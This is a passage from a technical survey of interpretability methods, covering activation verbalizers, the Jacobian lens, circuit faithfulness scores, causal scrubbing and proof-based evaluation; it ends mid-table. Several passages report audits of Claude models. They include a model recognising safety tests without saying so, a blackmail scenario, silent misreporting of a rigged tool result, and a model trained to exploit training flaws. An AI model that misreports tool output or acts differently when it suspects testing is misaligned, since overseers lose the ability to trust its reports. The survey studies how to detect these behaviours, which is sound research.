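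$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

For example, suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing that average gives a squared error of 0.5 for each. If the reconstructor outputs (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.6, 0.8) for the second, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.40. These average 0.24, so the variance explained is 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52. One good reconstruction and one poor one can therefore produce a middling score.

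Variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even as variance explained rose.

### Hidden codes and false claims

The verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code, in which word choice or word order carries information that a human reader can't see. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French only slightly lowered the variance explained, and this drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered the variance explained substantially,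 but those changes also remove information.

These tests would not catch a consistent error in meaning. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "carrots" for activations about rabbits and "cheese" for activations about mice. The reconstructor could learn both pairings and rebuild the vectors accurately, and it could do so equally well from a French translation of the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

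Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that the descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Simple linear classifiers did better than the verbalizer at classifying the same activations.

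The verbalizer often makes false claims. When describing a poem about a carrot, it quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the verbalizer's claims against the input, and found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

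One possible reason is that a false claim can still help the reconstructor. Deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting a false claim on the right topic hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king from that dynasty probably still moves the rebuilt vector in roughly the right direction.

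*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately and compares the verbalizer's own reconstructor with an independently trained one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because those claims were more likely to be true.

Claims about what a model suspects or plans are harder to check, because there is no text to compare them with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one such claim indirectly. Some descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations indicated that the model recognised a safety test without mentioning it in its output. Such descriptions became less common when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and more common when they added a vector associated with being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a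 summary for general readers, they appeared on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark but in less than 1% of real conversations.

The measure is useful for comparing conditions but not for estimating how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. In a scenario where the model could blackmail someone, suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own written reasoning. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response and apparently missed most of the relevant passages.

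### Editing a planned rhyme

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The descriptions of its activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line.

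The researchers took the description at the line break and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two vectors, $\Delta$, to change the activation at that position:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

When the strength $\alpha$ was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit didn't give the model a fully coherent new plan. Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer that earlier work had linked to planning.

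An edit that adds the word "mouse" to a description might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it has a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without adding any odd numbers, the model gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

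### The tool that returned 492

During a pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user but told the model to report results accurately. The model answered 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492.

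The user had asked for the tool's answer, but the model presented its own. From the NLA descriptions, the researchers inferred that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to this stored answer. This suggested an explanation other than deception. The descriptions referred to deception and to something being incorrect only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

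They then checked the account with an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool had returned anything. When the model produced its final answer, it attended to both the stored answer and the tool's result, but more strongly to the stored answer. The "ends in 91" feature outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output.

The two methods contributed different things. A verbalizer receives a single vector from one layer and one position, so it can describe only what the model represents there. If a description before the tool call mentions 491, that fits at least three algorithms:

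- The model stores 491 and copies it into the answer.
- The model ignores both numbers and solves the problem again at the end.
- The model compares the stored answer with the tool's result and keeps the one with the stronger signal.

All three algorithms include the state "the answer is 491" early on, but they connect it to the output differently, and a circuit describes those connections. The attribution graph supports something like the third algorithm, though it doesn't by itself show that the model makes an explicit comparison. A more direct test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" features and check whether the model switches to 492.

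Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that NLAs can't show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model runs. They suggest using NLAs to generate hypotheses and more resource-intensive methods to test them.

### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA's user can't choose what the description covers. Activation oracles are verbalizers that answer questions, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, giving yes-or-no classifications of a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

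The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation $v_i$. Early in the oracle's computation, the method adds the activation to the residual vector $h_i$ at that placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The scaling gives every added vector a suitable size, so the same oracle can read other kinds of vector, such as the difference between the activations of two models. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous method that used the models' internals. However, the oracles were often wrong and tended to answer even when they had little evidence.

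The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. They argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence. Their example is an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian before the prompt contained any plausible clue, which led the team to training examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. Without the descriptions, they would have had little reason to ask an oracle about Russian.

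A predictive concept decoder also answers questions, but it shows which concepts each answer is based on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, use an encoder that compresses each activation $a$ before the decoder sees it:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

TopK keeps the 16 highest values out of 32,768 and sets the rest to zero, so at most 16 concepts are active for each token. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to a particular answer. The encoder and decoder are first trained together to predict how ordinary web text continues. The decoder is then trained to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its users. A separate automated process labels the concepts.

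Huang and colleagues used this method to study why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When they asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases. Date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Meng and others had earlier corrected the error by suppressing date-related neurons, which supports the decoder's answer.

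Another example is less convincing. The decoder was asked whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself when it refused harmful requests, and it cited legal liability about half the time. A concept whose label mentions "legal or formal contexts" was highly active on 48 of 50 requests. But the label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active for other reasons.

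The compression can also make the decoder miss harmful requests. On one type of prompt designed to get around the model's safety training, removing the limit on concepts more than tripled the rate at which the decoder recognised the harmful request. Without the limit, however, its answers could no longer be traced to 16 labelled concepts.

### Reading the activation or just the input?

A verbalizer may infer the input text and then answer from its own knowledge, without revealing anything about the target model's processing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers. For example, the target model reads about the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. The table shows the average accuracy over six types of fact.

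| What the answering model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Input text, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Activations, with training to read them | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| One activation, without such training | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Answering questions from activations worked no better than answering them from the input text. The researchers also trained a model to rebuild the input from the activations, then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. On most tasks, this method did about as well as the trained verbalizer, so a verbalizer could get similar scores by recovering the input.

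For a stricter test, the researchers taught target models facts about invented people and then gave them prompts that did not contain those facts. When the people's attributes matched what their names suggested, the trained verbalizer identified the correct country for 72% of them. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes and to zero when they used made-up attributes, so the verbalizer had apparently been relying on the names.

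In the reverse case, where the verbalizer knew about the invented people and the target model did not, the verbalizer still got 12% to 45% of answers right, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing might explain the lower scores, but the higher ones suggest that the verbalizer was reporting its own knowledge.

Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the invented-people test. When the prompt contained only a name, their oracles for open models were about 14% accurate, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although less varied training worked about as well for it. Neither these answers nor the secret words in the other test were in the input, so the oracles must have obtained some information from the activations. But 14% is low, since the target models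 correctly answered more than 80% of direct questions about the same people.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists input recovery as a problem that makes oracles hard to evaluate. NLAs are partly protected because their descriptions are shorter than many of the texts the activations come from, so they can't reproduce those texts in full. But they sometimes quote the input, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score well on all their tests of known information.

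Another experiment tested whether NLAs could reveal information absent from the input. The researchers had an AI agent investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in its training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data found the underlying motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one. This is useful for an audit, but the information could have come from the verbalizer's own parameters rather than the activations, because the NLA's models started as copies of the altered Haiku.

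### Training a model to explain itself

If the verbalizer's own knowledge can mislead, it may matter which model does the explaining. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, who first released the work in November 2025, tested whether a model explains itself better than another model can. They trained models to answer three kinds of question, using the results of existing interpretability methods as the correct answers:

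- Which inputs activate a given feature?
- Would replacing an activation change the model's output, and if so, to what?
- Would removing a hint from a multiple-choice question change the model's answer, and if so, to what?

For the second question, the target model might complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The explainer has to predict whether inserting an activation from "Rome is the capital of" would change this to "Italy". The target model stays fixed, so a model "explaining itself" is a fine-tuned copy explaining the original. The next table shows how often explainers got both parts of an answer right when the target was Qwen3-8B.

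| Explainer | Replacing an activation | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The low scores in the last row are consistent with the 36 + 59 example, where Claude, without training to explain its own computation, described a method that did not match the traced one. Training the explainer helped a great deal, especially when the explainer was a copy of the target model. Belinda Li and colleagues call the advantage of using a copy privileged access.

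The results for features suggest that much of the advantage may come from an explaining model and its target using similar directions for similar concepts, which makes the target's vectors easier to read. For features from Llama 3.1 8B, another model scored the explanations out of 100 by how well they matched existing labels. The copy of the target scored 76.2, but the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and a chat version of the target scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, but first training a mapping between its activations and the target's raised this to 74.1.

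Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy of Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure. Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

These explainers come closer to describing operations than NLAs do, because two of the three questions are about what an intervention would change. However, each answer predicts the result of only one experiment. Because accuracy is 64%, a researcher who needs the result of a particular patch should run it. The predictions would be more useful for choosing which of many patches to try.

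### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic introduced a method without a trained verbalizer in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that it tends to make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, it uses one matrix:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

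The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at position $t$ affects the final residual vector at the same or a later position $t'$. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 texts brings out what an activation usually does, rather than what it does in one context.

Unlike the Jacobian lens, the logit lens applies $W_U$ to an activation without first multiplying it by $J_\ell$. Suppose a middle-layer activation is (1, 0), and later layers usually turn this direction into (0, 1). If the rows of $W_U$ are (1, 0) for "web" and (0, 1) for "spider", the logit lens ranks "web" first. The Jacobian lens converts the activation to (0, 1) before applying $W_U$, so it ranks "spider" first.

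The lens gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 of these directions were active. Together, they accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations, beyond what random directions would explain. Anthropic concluded that a model can readily put only a small part of its internal activity into words.

The researchers tested whether this small part matters by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but replacing it with another item's put the new item among the model's top five outputs 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

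This result partly follows from the method, because the researchers chose the lens directions for their effect on output words. Their tests of unstated intermediate steps are more informative. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 90 prompts with a similar unstated step, swapping the part made of lens directions changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder worked 28% of the time, but only 6% when the researchers stopped that swap from affecting the lens directions.

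Other behaviour hardly depended on these directions. After the model read a Spanish passage, replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one made it identify the language as French and name Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width without any numbers appearing in the lens. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and changing them changed its answer. The model can therefore use the same information through different directions for different behaviours, and the lens can read only some of those directions.

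A list of words from the lens may therefore leave out much of a circuit's mechanism. The lens can show the order of some steps. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5, but the list doesn't show how the network gets from 21 to 42.

The 10% figure is a share of variance, which measures how much activations differ in size and direction. A small share can still carry information that strongly affects the output. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Anthropic's researchers consider it an incomplete picture of what the model can verbalise. Some features found by sparse autoencoders affected the next MLP layer more strongly than the lens directions did, which suggests that the lens misses part of what it is meant to find.

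Other researchers have used the idea to evaluate verbalizers. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blank and colleagues tested whether NLAs and similar methods reveal the intermediate variables that Qwen3.6-27B computes, which they call the contents of its global workspace. To pass, a verbalizer must do more than recover the input text, but the test doesn't independently establish that the workspace has the limits Anthropic describes.

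Anthropic also applied the lens to a case from the Opus 4.6 audit that closely resembles the rigged-tool case. The model silently replaced a tool's wrong result with the correct value. The word "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything, and "secret" appeared just after the wrong result. The system prompt had already described tool calls as private, which would explain the early "hiding" without assuming that the model planned to deceive the user from the start.

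## Measuring how much of the behaviour an explanation covers

An explanation, such as a list of words from the Jacobian lens, can be accurate and still leave out most of the computation. Researchers estimate how much is missing by disabling or scrambling every part of the model that the explanation leaves out, then checking how much of the behaviour remains.

### Scoring a circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, score a circuit by its normalised faithfulness:

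$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is usually a logit difference, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". $N$ is the full model, and $C$ is the model with all activations outside the circuit ablated (replaced with other values). $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, the model with everything ablated.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 2.7 for the circuit and −0.5 for the empty circuit. The faithfulness is (2.7 + 0.5)/(3.5 + 0.5) = 0.8. If the empty circuit had a logit difference of 2 instead, the faithfulness would be (2.7 − 2)/(3.5 − 2) ≈ 0.47, because much of the preference for the right answer would remain without any circuit. Wang and colleagues used the plain ratio $m(C)/m(N)$ when they reported 87% for their name circuit. In this example, that ratio would be 77% in both cases.

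The whole network always scores 1, so a high score means little unless the circuit is small. The score can also go above 1 if the circuit omits components that make the right answer less likely, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads.

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they ablate part of a model. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices. They then retested the name circuit and found that its score depended heavily on the method:

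- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores.
- Replacing a head's output with its output on another prompt gave lower scores than replacing it with an average.
- Ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies also lowered the scores.

The version that ablates connections and respects token positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues proposed. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

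The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before dividing the circuit's by the full model's, or divide on each prompt and then average. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.4. Averaging first gives 1.7/2.05, or 83%. Dividing first gives 75% and 400%, which average 238%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher figures, with a few prompts scoring in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score even if it behaves differently from the model on many prompts.

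Some of these choices have no correct answer, because the ablation helps to define the task. Miller and colleagues show this with the compiled Tracr model that outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its attention head receives token positions directly from the input. These are the same for every text of a given length, so replacing them with the values from another text of that length changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. The connection becomes essential if the values are replaced with zeros, because this removes the position information.

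An earlier study tested three search algorithms that replace activations with ones from other texts, but it used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the algorithms' own type of ablation, and had all three score individual connections, the algorithms recovered it perfectly.

In the name task, zero ablation likewise suits someone who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Averages over prompts with three different names are better if the question is only how the model picks the right name.

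### What the benchmark shows

Mueller and colleagues fix the prompts and the contrasting prompts so that methods for finding circuits can compete on equal terms. They test each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and combine the results into two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

$C_k$ is a circuit containing a fraction $k$ of the model's connections. CPR is higher for circuits that do better on the task. CMD measures how far the circuits are from matching the full model, so 0 is best.

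Several of the strongest methods are versions of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. The table gives CMD for three of the benchmark's tasks.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
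| Attribution patching, contrasting prompts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over several steps | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The gap between the second and third rows comes from the choice of ablation alone. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the gap partly reflects the test, which also ablates with contrasting prompts.

CMD also depends little on circuits small enough for a person to read. Half of the score comes from circuits with more than 50% of the connections. If a method's circuits failed completely with up to 1% of the connections and matched the model perfectly with 2% or more, its CMD would be about 0.014, as good as the best results in the table.

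*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark. In one entry, Nikankin and others drew repeated samples of the training prompts and dropped connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. This brought CMD down to 0.02 on the GPT-2 name task, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama it did worse than ordinary attribution patching, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09.

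The results for Gemma 2 on the name task show how different the two scores are. One existing method had a CMD of 0.04 and a CPR of 3.20, which means its circuits averaged more than three times the full model's logit difference. The two scores must come from different sets of circuits, because circuits that averaged 3.20 would have a CMD of at least 2.20. Presumably one set contained only helpful connections, while the other included harmful ones too.

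Work from 2026 has found further sources of error:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that most studies keep every outgoing connection of the components they select. This can inflate the score, because the components may use connections that are not in the proposed circuit.
- *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates how much a score can change just because researchers drew a different sample of test prompts. On sequence-completion tasks, the figure was 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points. On one task about coloured boxes, it was about 122 points, because the empty circuit did almost as well as the full model and the denominator of $f$ was close to zero.
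- *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a single prompt whose error score was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections and rose to about 80 when the circuit grew. Its explanation is the way the score interacts with the distribution of connection strengths, and not that the circuit lacked important connections.

A difference of a few points between two circuits may therefore mean nothing, and it's worth reporting $m(C)$, $m(N)$ and $m(\varnothing)$ separately.

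### A score for the subgraph, not for the words

The formula for $f$ does not use the labels, so swapping two of them does not change the score, as in the head-swapping test.

The benchmark's arithmetic results suggest that researchers can locate the connections that matter for addition without having a good account of what those connections do. Circuits for arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B had a CMD of 0.00. Mueller and colleagues also tested whether the model adds by computing a "carry the one" variable. They looked for that variable with distributed alignment search and measured IIA, the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. IIA was 65% in the best layer, whereas the same method reached 99% for a variable holding the answer to an easy science question.

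### Causal scrubbing

In a stricter test, the description determines which activations to replace. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) starts from a hypothesis with three parts: a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a correspondence between their nodes. If, under the interpretation, a node records only whether a number is above 3, its activation on an input with a 5 should be interchangeable with its activation on an input with an 8. The procedure makes all such swaps at once.

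Suppose the model receives three numbers and the hypothesis is that node A checks whether the first is above 3, node B checks whether the second is above 3, and node D is true if either check succeeds. For the input (5, 1, 7), D should be true. Scrubbing works backwards from the output:

1. It picks a random input on which D should also be true, such as (2, 6, 4).
2. To compute D for that input, it needs A and B. It takes A from an input whose first number is also 3 or less, such as (1, 9, 0), and B from one whose second number is also above 3, such as (8, 5, 2).
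3. It takes everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, including the third number, from other random inputs.

D now depends on a mixture of unrelated inputs, but if the hypothesis is right, it should still come out true. Repeating this many times gives an average loss for the scrubbed model, which researchers convert to a percentage:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

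Like faithfulness, this percentage can be negative or exceed 100%, and it depends on the baseline. Redwood's default baseline shuffles the correct answers among the inputs, which gives a higher loss than an informed guess would, as the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* notes. Redwood used this measure to test an account of how a small transformer decides whether brackets are balanced. The most detailed version recovered 72% of the loss, but the scrubbed model still did worse than a model that ignored the input would have done. Its loss was 1.22, compared with 0.57 for always giving "balanced" a probability of 26%.

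### The induction test

Redwood's best-known result concerns induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the token that followed the current one last time. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the usual account of them in a two-layer attention-only model. The test covers tokens after which induction tends to help, and the model's loss on these was 0.160. The loss rose to 0.213 when the researchers gave the induction heads a different, randomly chosen text. They measured how much of this 0.053 difference each hypothesis recovered.

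In the usual account, the heads' queries and values depend only on the token at the current position, and their keys depend only on a previous-token head. This account recovered 35%, for a loss of about 0.194. Some of the people who had developed it guessed the result roughly correctly when the researchers described the experiment to them, so specialists already knew that the account was a simplification.

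The researchers then revised the hypothesis step by step. The table gives the percentage recovered when they scrubbed only the queries, keys or values, and when they scrubbed all three.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
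| Also treats three heads that attend to repeats of a token as if they attended to the token itself | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| Also allows for places where the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The 86% hypothesis comes from Redwood's main post. The last row handles cases such as "I've", where the previous-token head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". Another version recovered 91% by leaving several first-layer heads unscrubbed. The researchers liked it less because it makes fewer claims about what those heads do.

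This description of the heads is better than the usual one, but it is much longer, and "attends to the token after the last occurrence" is no longer an adequate summary.

### Wrong hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing can give a perfect score to a false hypothesis. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives the example of a program that should add up four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. The program adds an extra 2 to the correct total, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last number, so scrubbing replaces that number at random. Half of the time the number stays the same and the error is still 2. In a quarter of cases, 1 becomes −1 and the error falls to 0, and in another quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Looking at individual examples would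 expose the problem, which is more likely to arise when a model performs poorly.

Scrubbing also can't distinguish between descriptions that always give the same result. If all the numbers are positive, a program that checks whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ passes as one that checks whether $x_0 > x_1$. Scrubbing could tell them apart only if the hypothesis described the intermediate steps. Labels have a similar weakness when two features always occur together in the data. If every Texan city in a dataset appeared next to the word "Texas", scrubbing could not distinguish a detector of Texan cities from a detector of that word.

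In the original post, Redwood warned about correlated features. It also pointed out that an explanation can look more complete than it is if it ignores components that inhibit the behaviour.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the creators of causal scrubbing, later judged it the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but said few people had built on it, partly because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. Results from the method helped persuade his team to give up interpretability research a few months later. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy model, and recommended judging methods by how useful they are on practical tasks instead.

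### Proofs that use a mechanism

A proof has to allow for the worst case, whereas errors can cancel out in an average. For this reason, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to grade explanations. If we understand how a model works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without checking every input.

One study trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so for the input 40, 40, 40, 41, the 41 gets about 53% of the attention.

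Running the model on all $64^4$ inputs, or about 16.8 million, would prove its accuracy. A shorter proof treats the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path separately. Gross and colleagues showed that if a model of this type is right on certain simpler inputs that contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full input. For example, the proof covers 5, 9, 30, 12 by checking inputs such as 5, 5, 30, 12 and 9, 9, 30, 12.

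Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They put all the numbers well below the maximum into one group and assume the model receives the worst of them.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Also group the small numbers | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
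| The same, without the adjustment below | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee weakens quickly in the proofs that follow.

The adjustment in the last row applies to sums of two terms that depend on the same variable. Suppose one term is 0 when $y = 1$ and 10 when $y = 2$, while the other is 10 when $y = 1$ and 0 when $y = 2$. Their sum is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each term separately can guarantee only that it is at least 0, because the two minimums occur at different values of $y$. If we know that the second term depends mostly on $y$, we can move its average for each $y$ into the first term before taking the minimum, which raises the guaranteed value to 10 in this example.

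To judge understanding, we have to consider the bound together with the length of the proof, because checking every input gives the tightest bound and requires no explanation. Gross and colleagues also count a proof's unexplained dimensions, the values it must look up in the model because no part of the explanation predicts them. The count falls from about $2^{30}$ for checking every input to about $2^{14}$ for the second proof.

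### Why unstructured error is costly

The short proofs lose accuracy because the mechanism is only approximately right. The table of attention scores is very close to a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention, and this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But the table is a product of four matrices, and to save time, a proof may approximate each matrix separately. The proof then has to allow for the worst possible combination of the four errors. Gross and colleagues found that this worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

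Simple addition shows the same effect. If 100 unrelated errors are each +1 or −1, their sum is typically about 10 in size. A proof that uses no information about how the errors relate can only show that the sum is at most 100 in size.

Models that fitted the single pattern more closely tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same type, which suggests that the bound measures how faithful the explanation is. But in larger networks, there may be no short explanation of why small errors don't add up. Gross and colleagues suggest arguing about what typically happens instead of seeking worst-case guarantees. They have not extended the method to models with MLP layers or layer normalization. Proving a model's accuracy also doesn't show that the words used to describe each step are correct.

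### Provable guarantees for circuits

Later work has tried to prove that a circuit matches its model. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's outputs, then checks that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount anywhere in a continuous region around each input. A second version lets the ablated activations vary over a continuous range, which removes the need to pick one replacement value.

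The experiments used small image classifiers. Circuits chosen by testing sample inputs matched the model throughout the region only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. Certified circuits always matched it and were only slightly larger, with about 19 filters instead of 16 on one standard dataset. On that dataset, however, finding a certified circuit took nearly 50 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for one chosen by testing samples. Current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

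Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" can mean several things. In their example, a network combines six components with the XOR operation, under which two identical values cancel out:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
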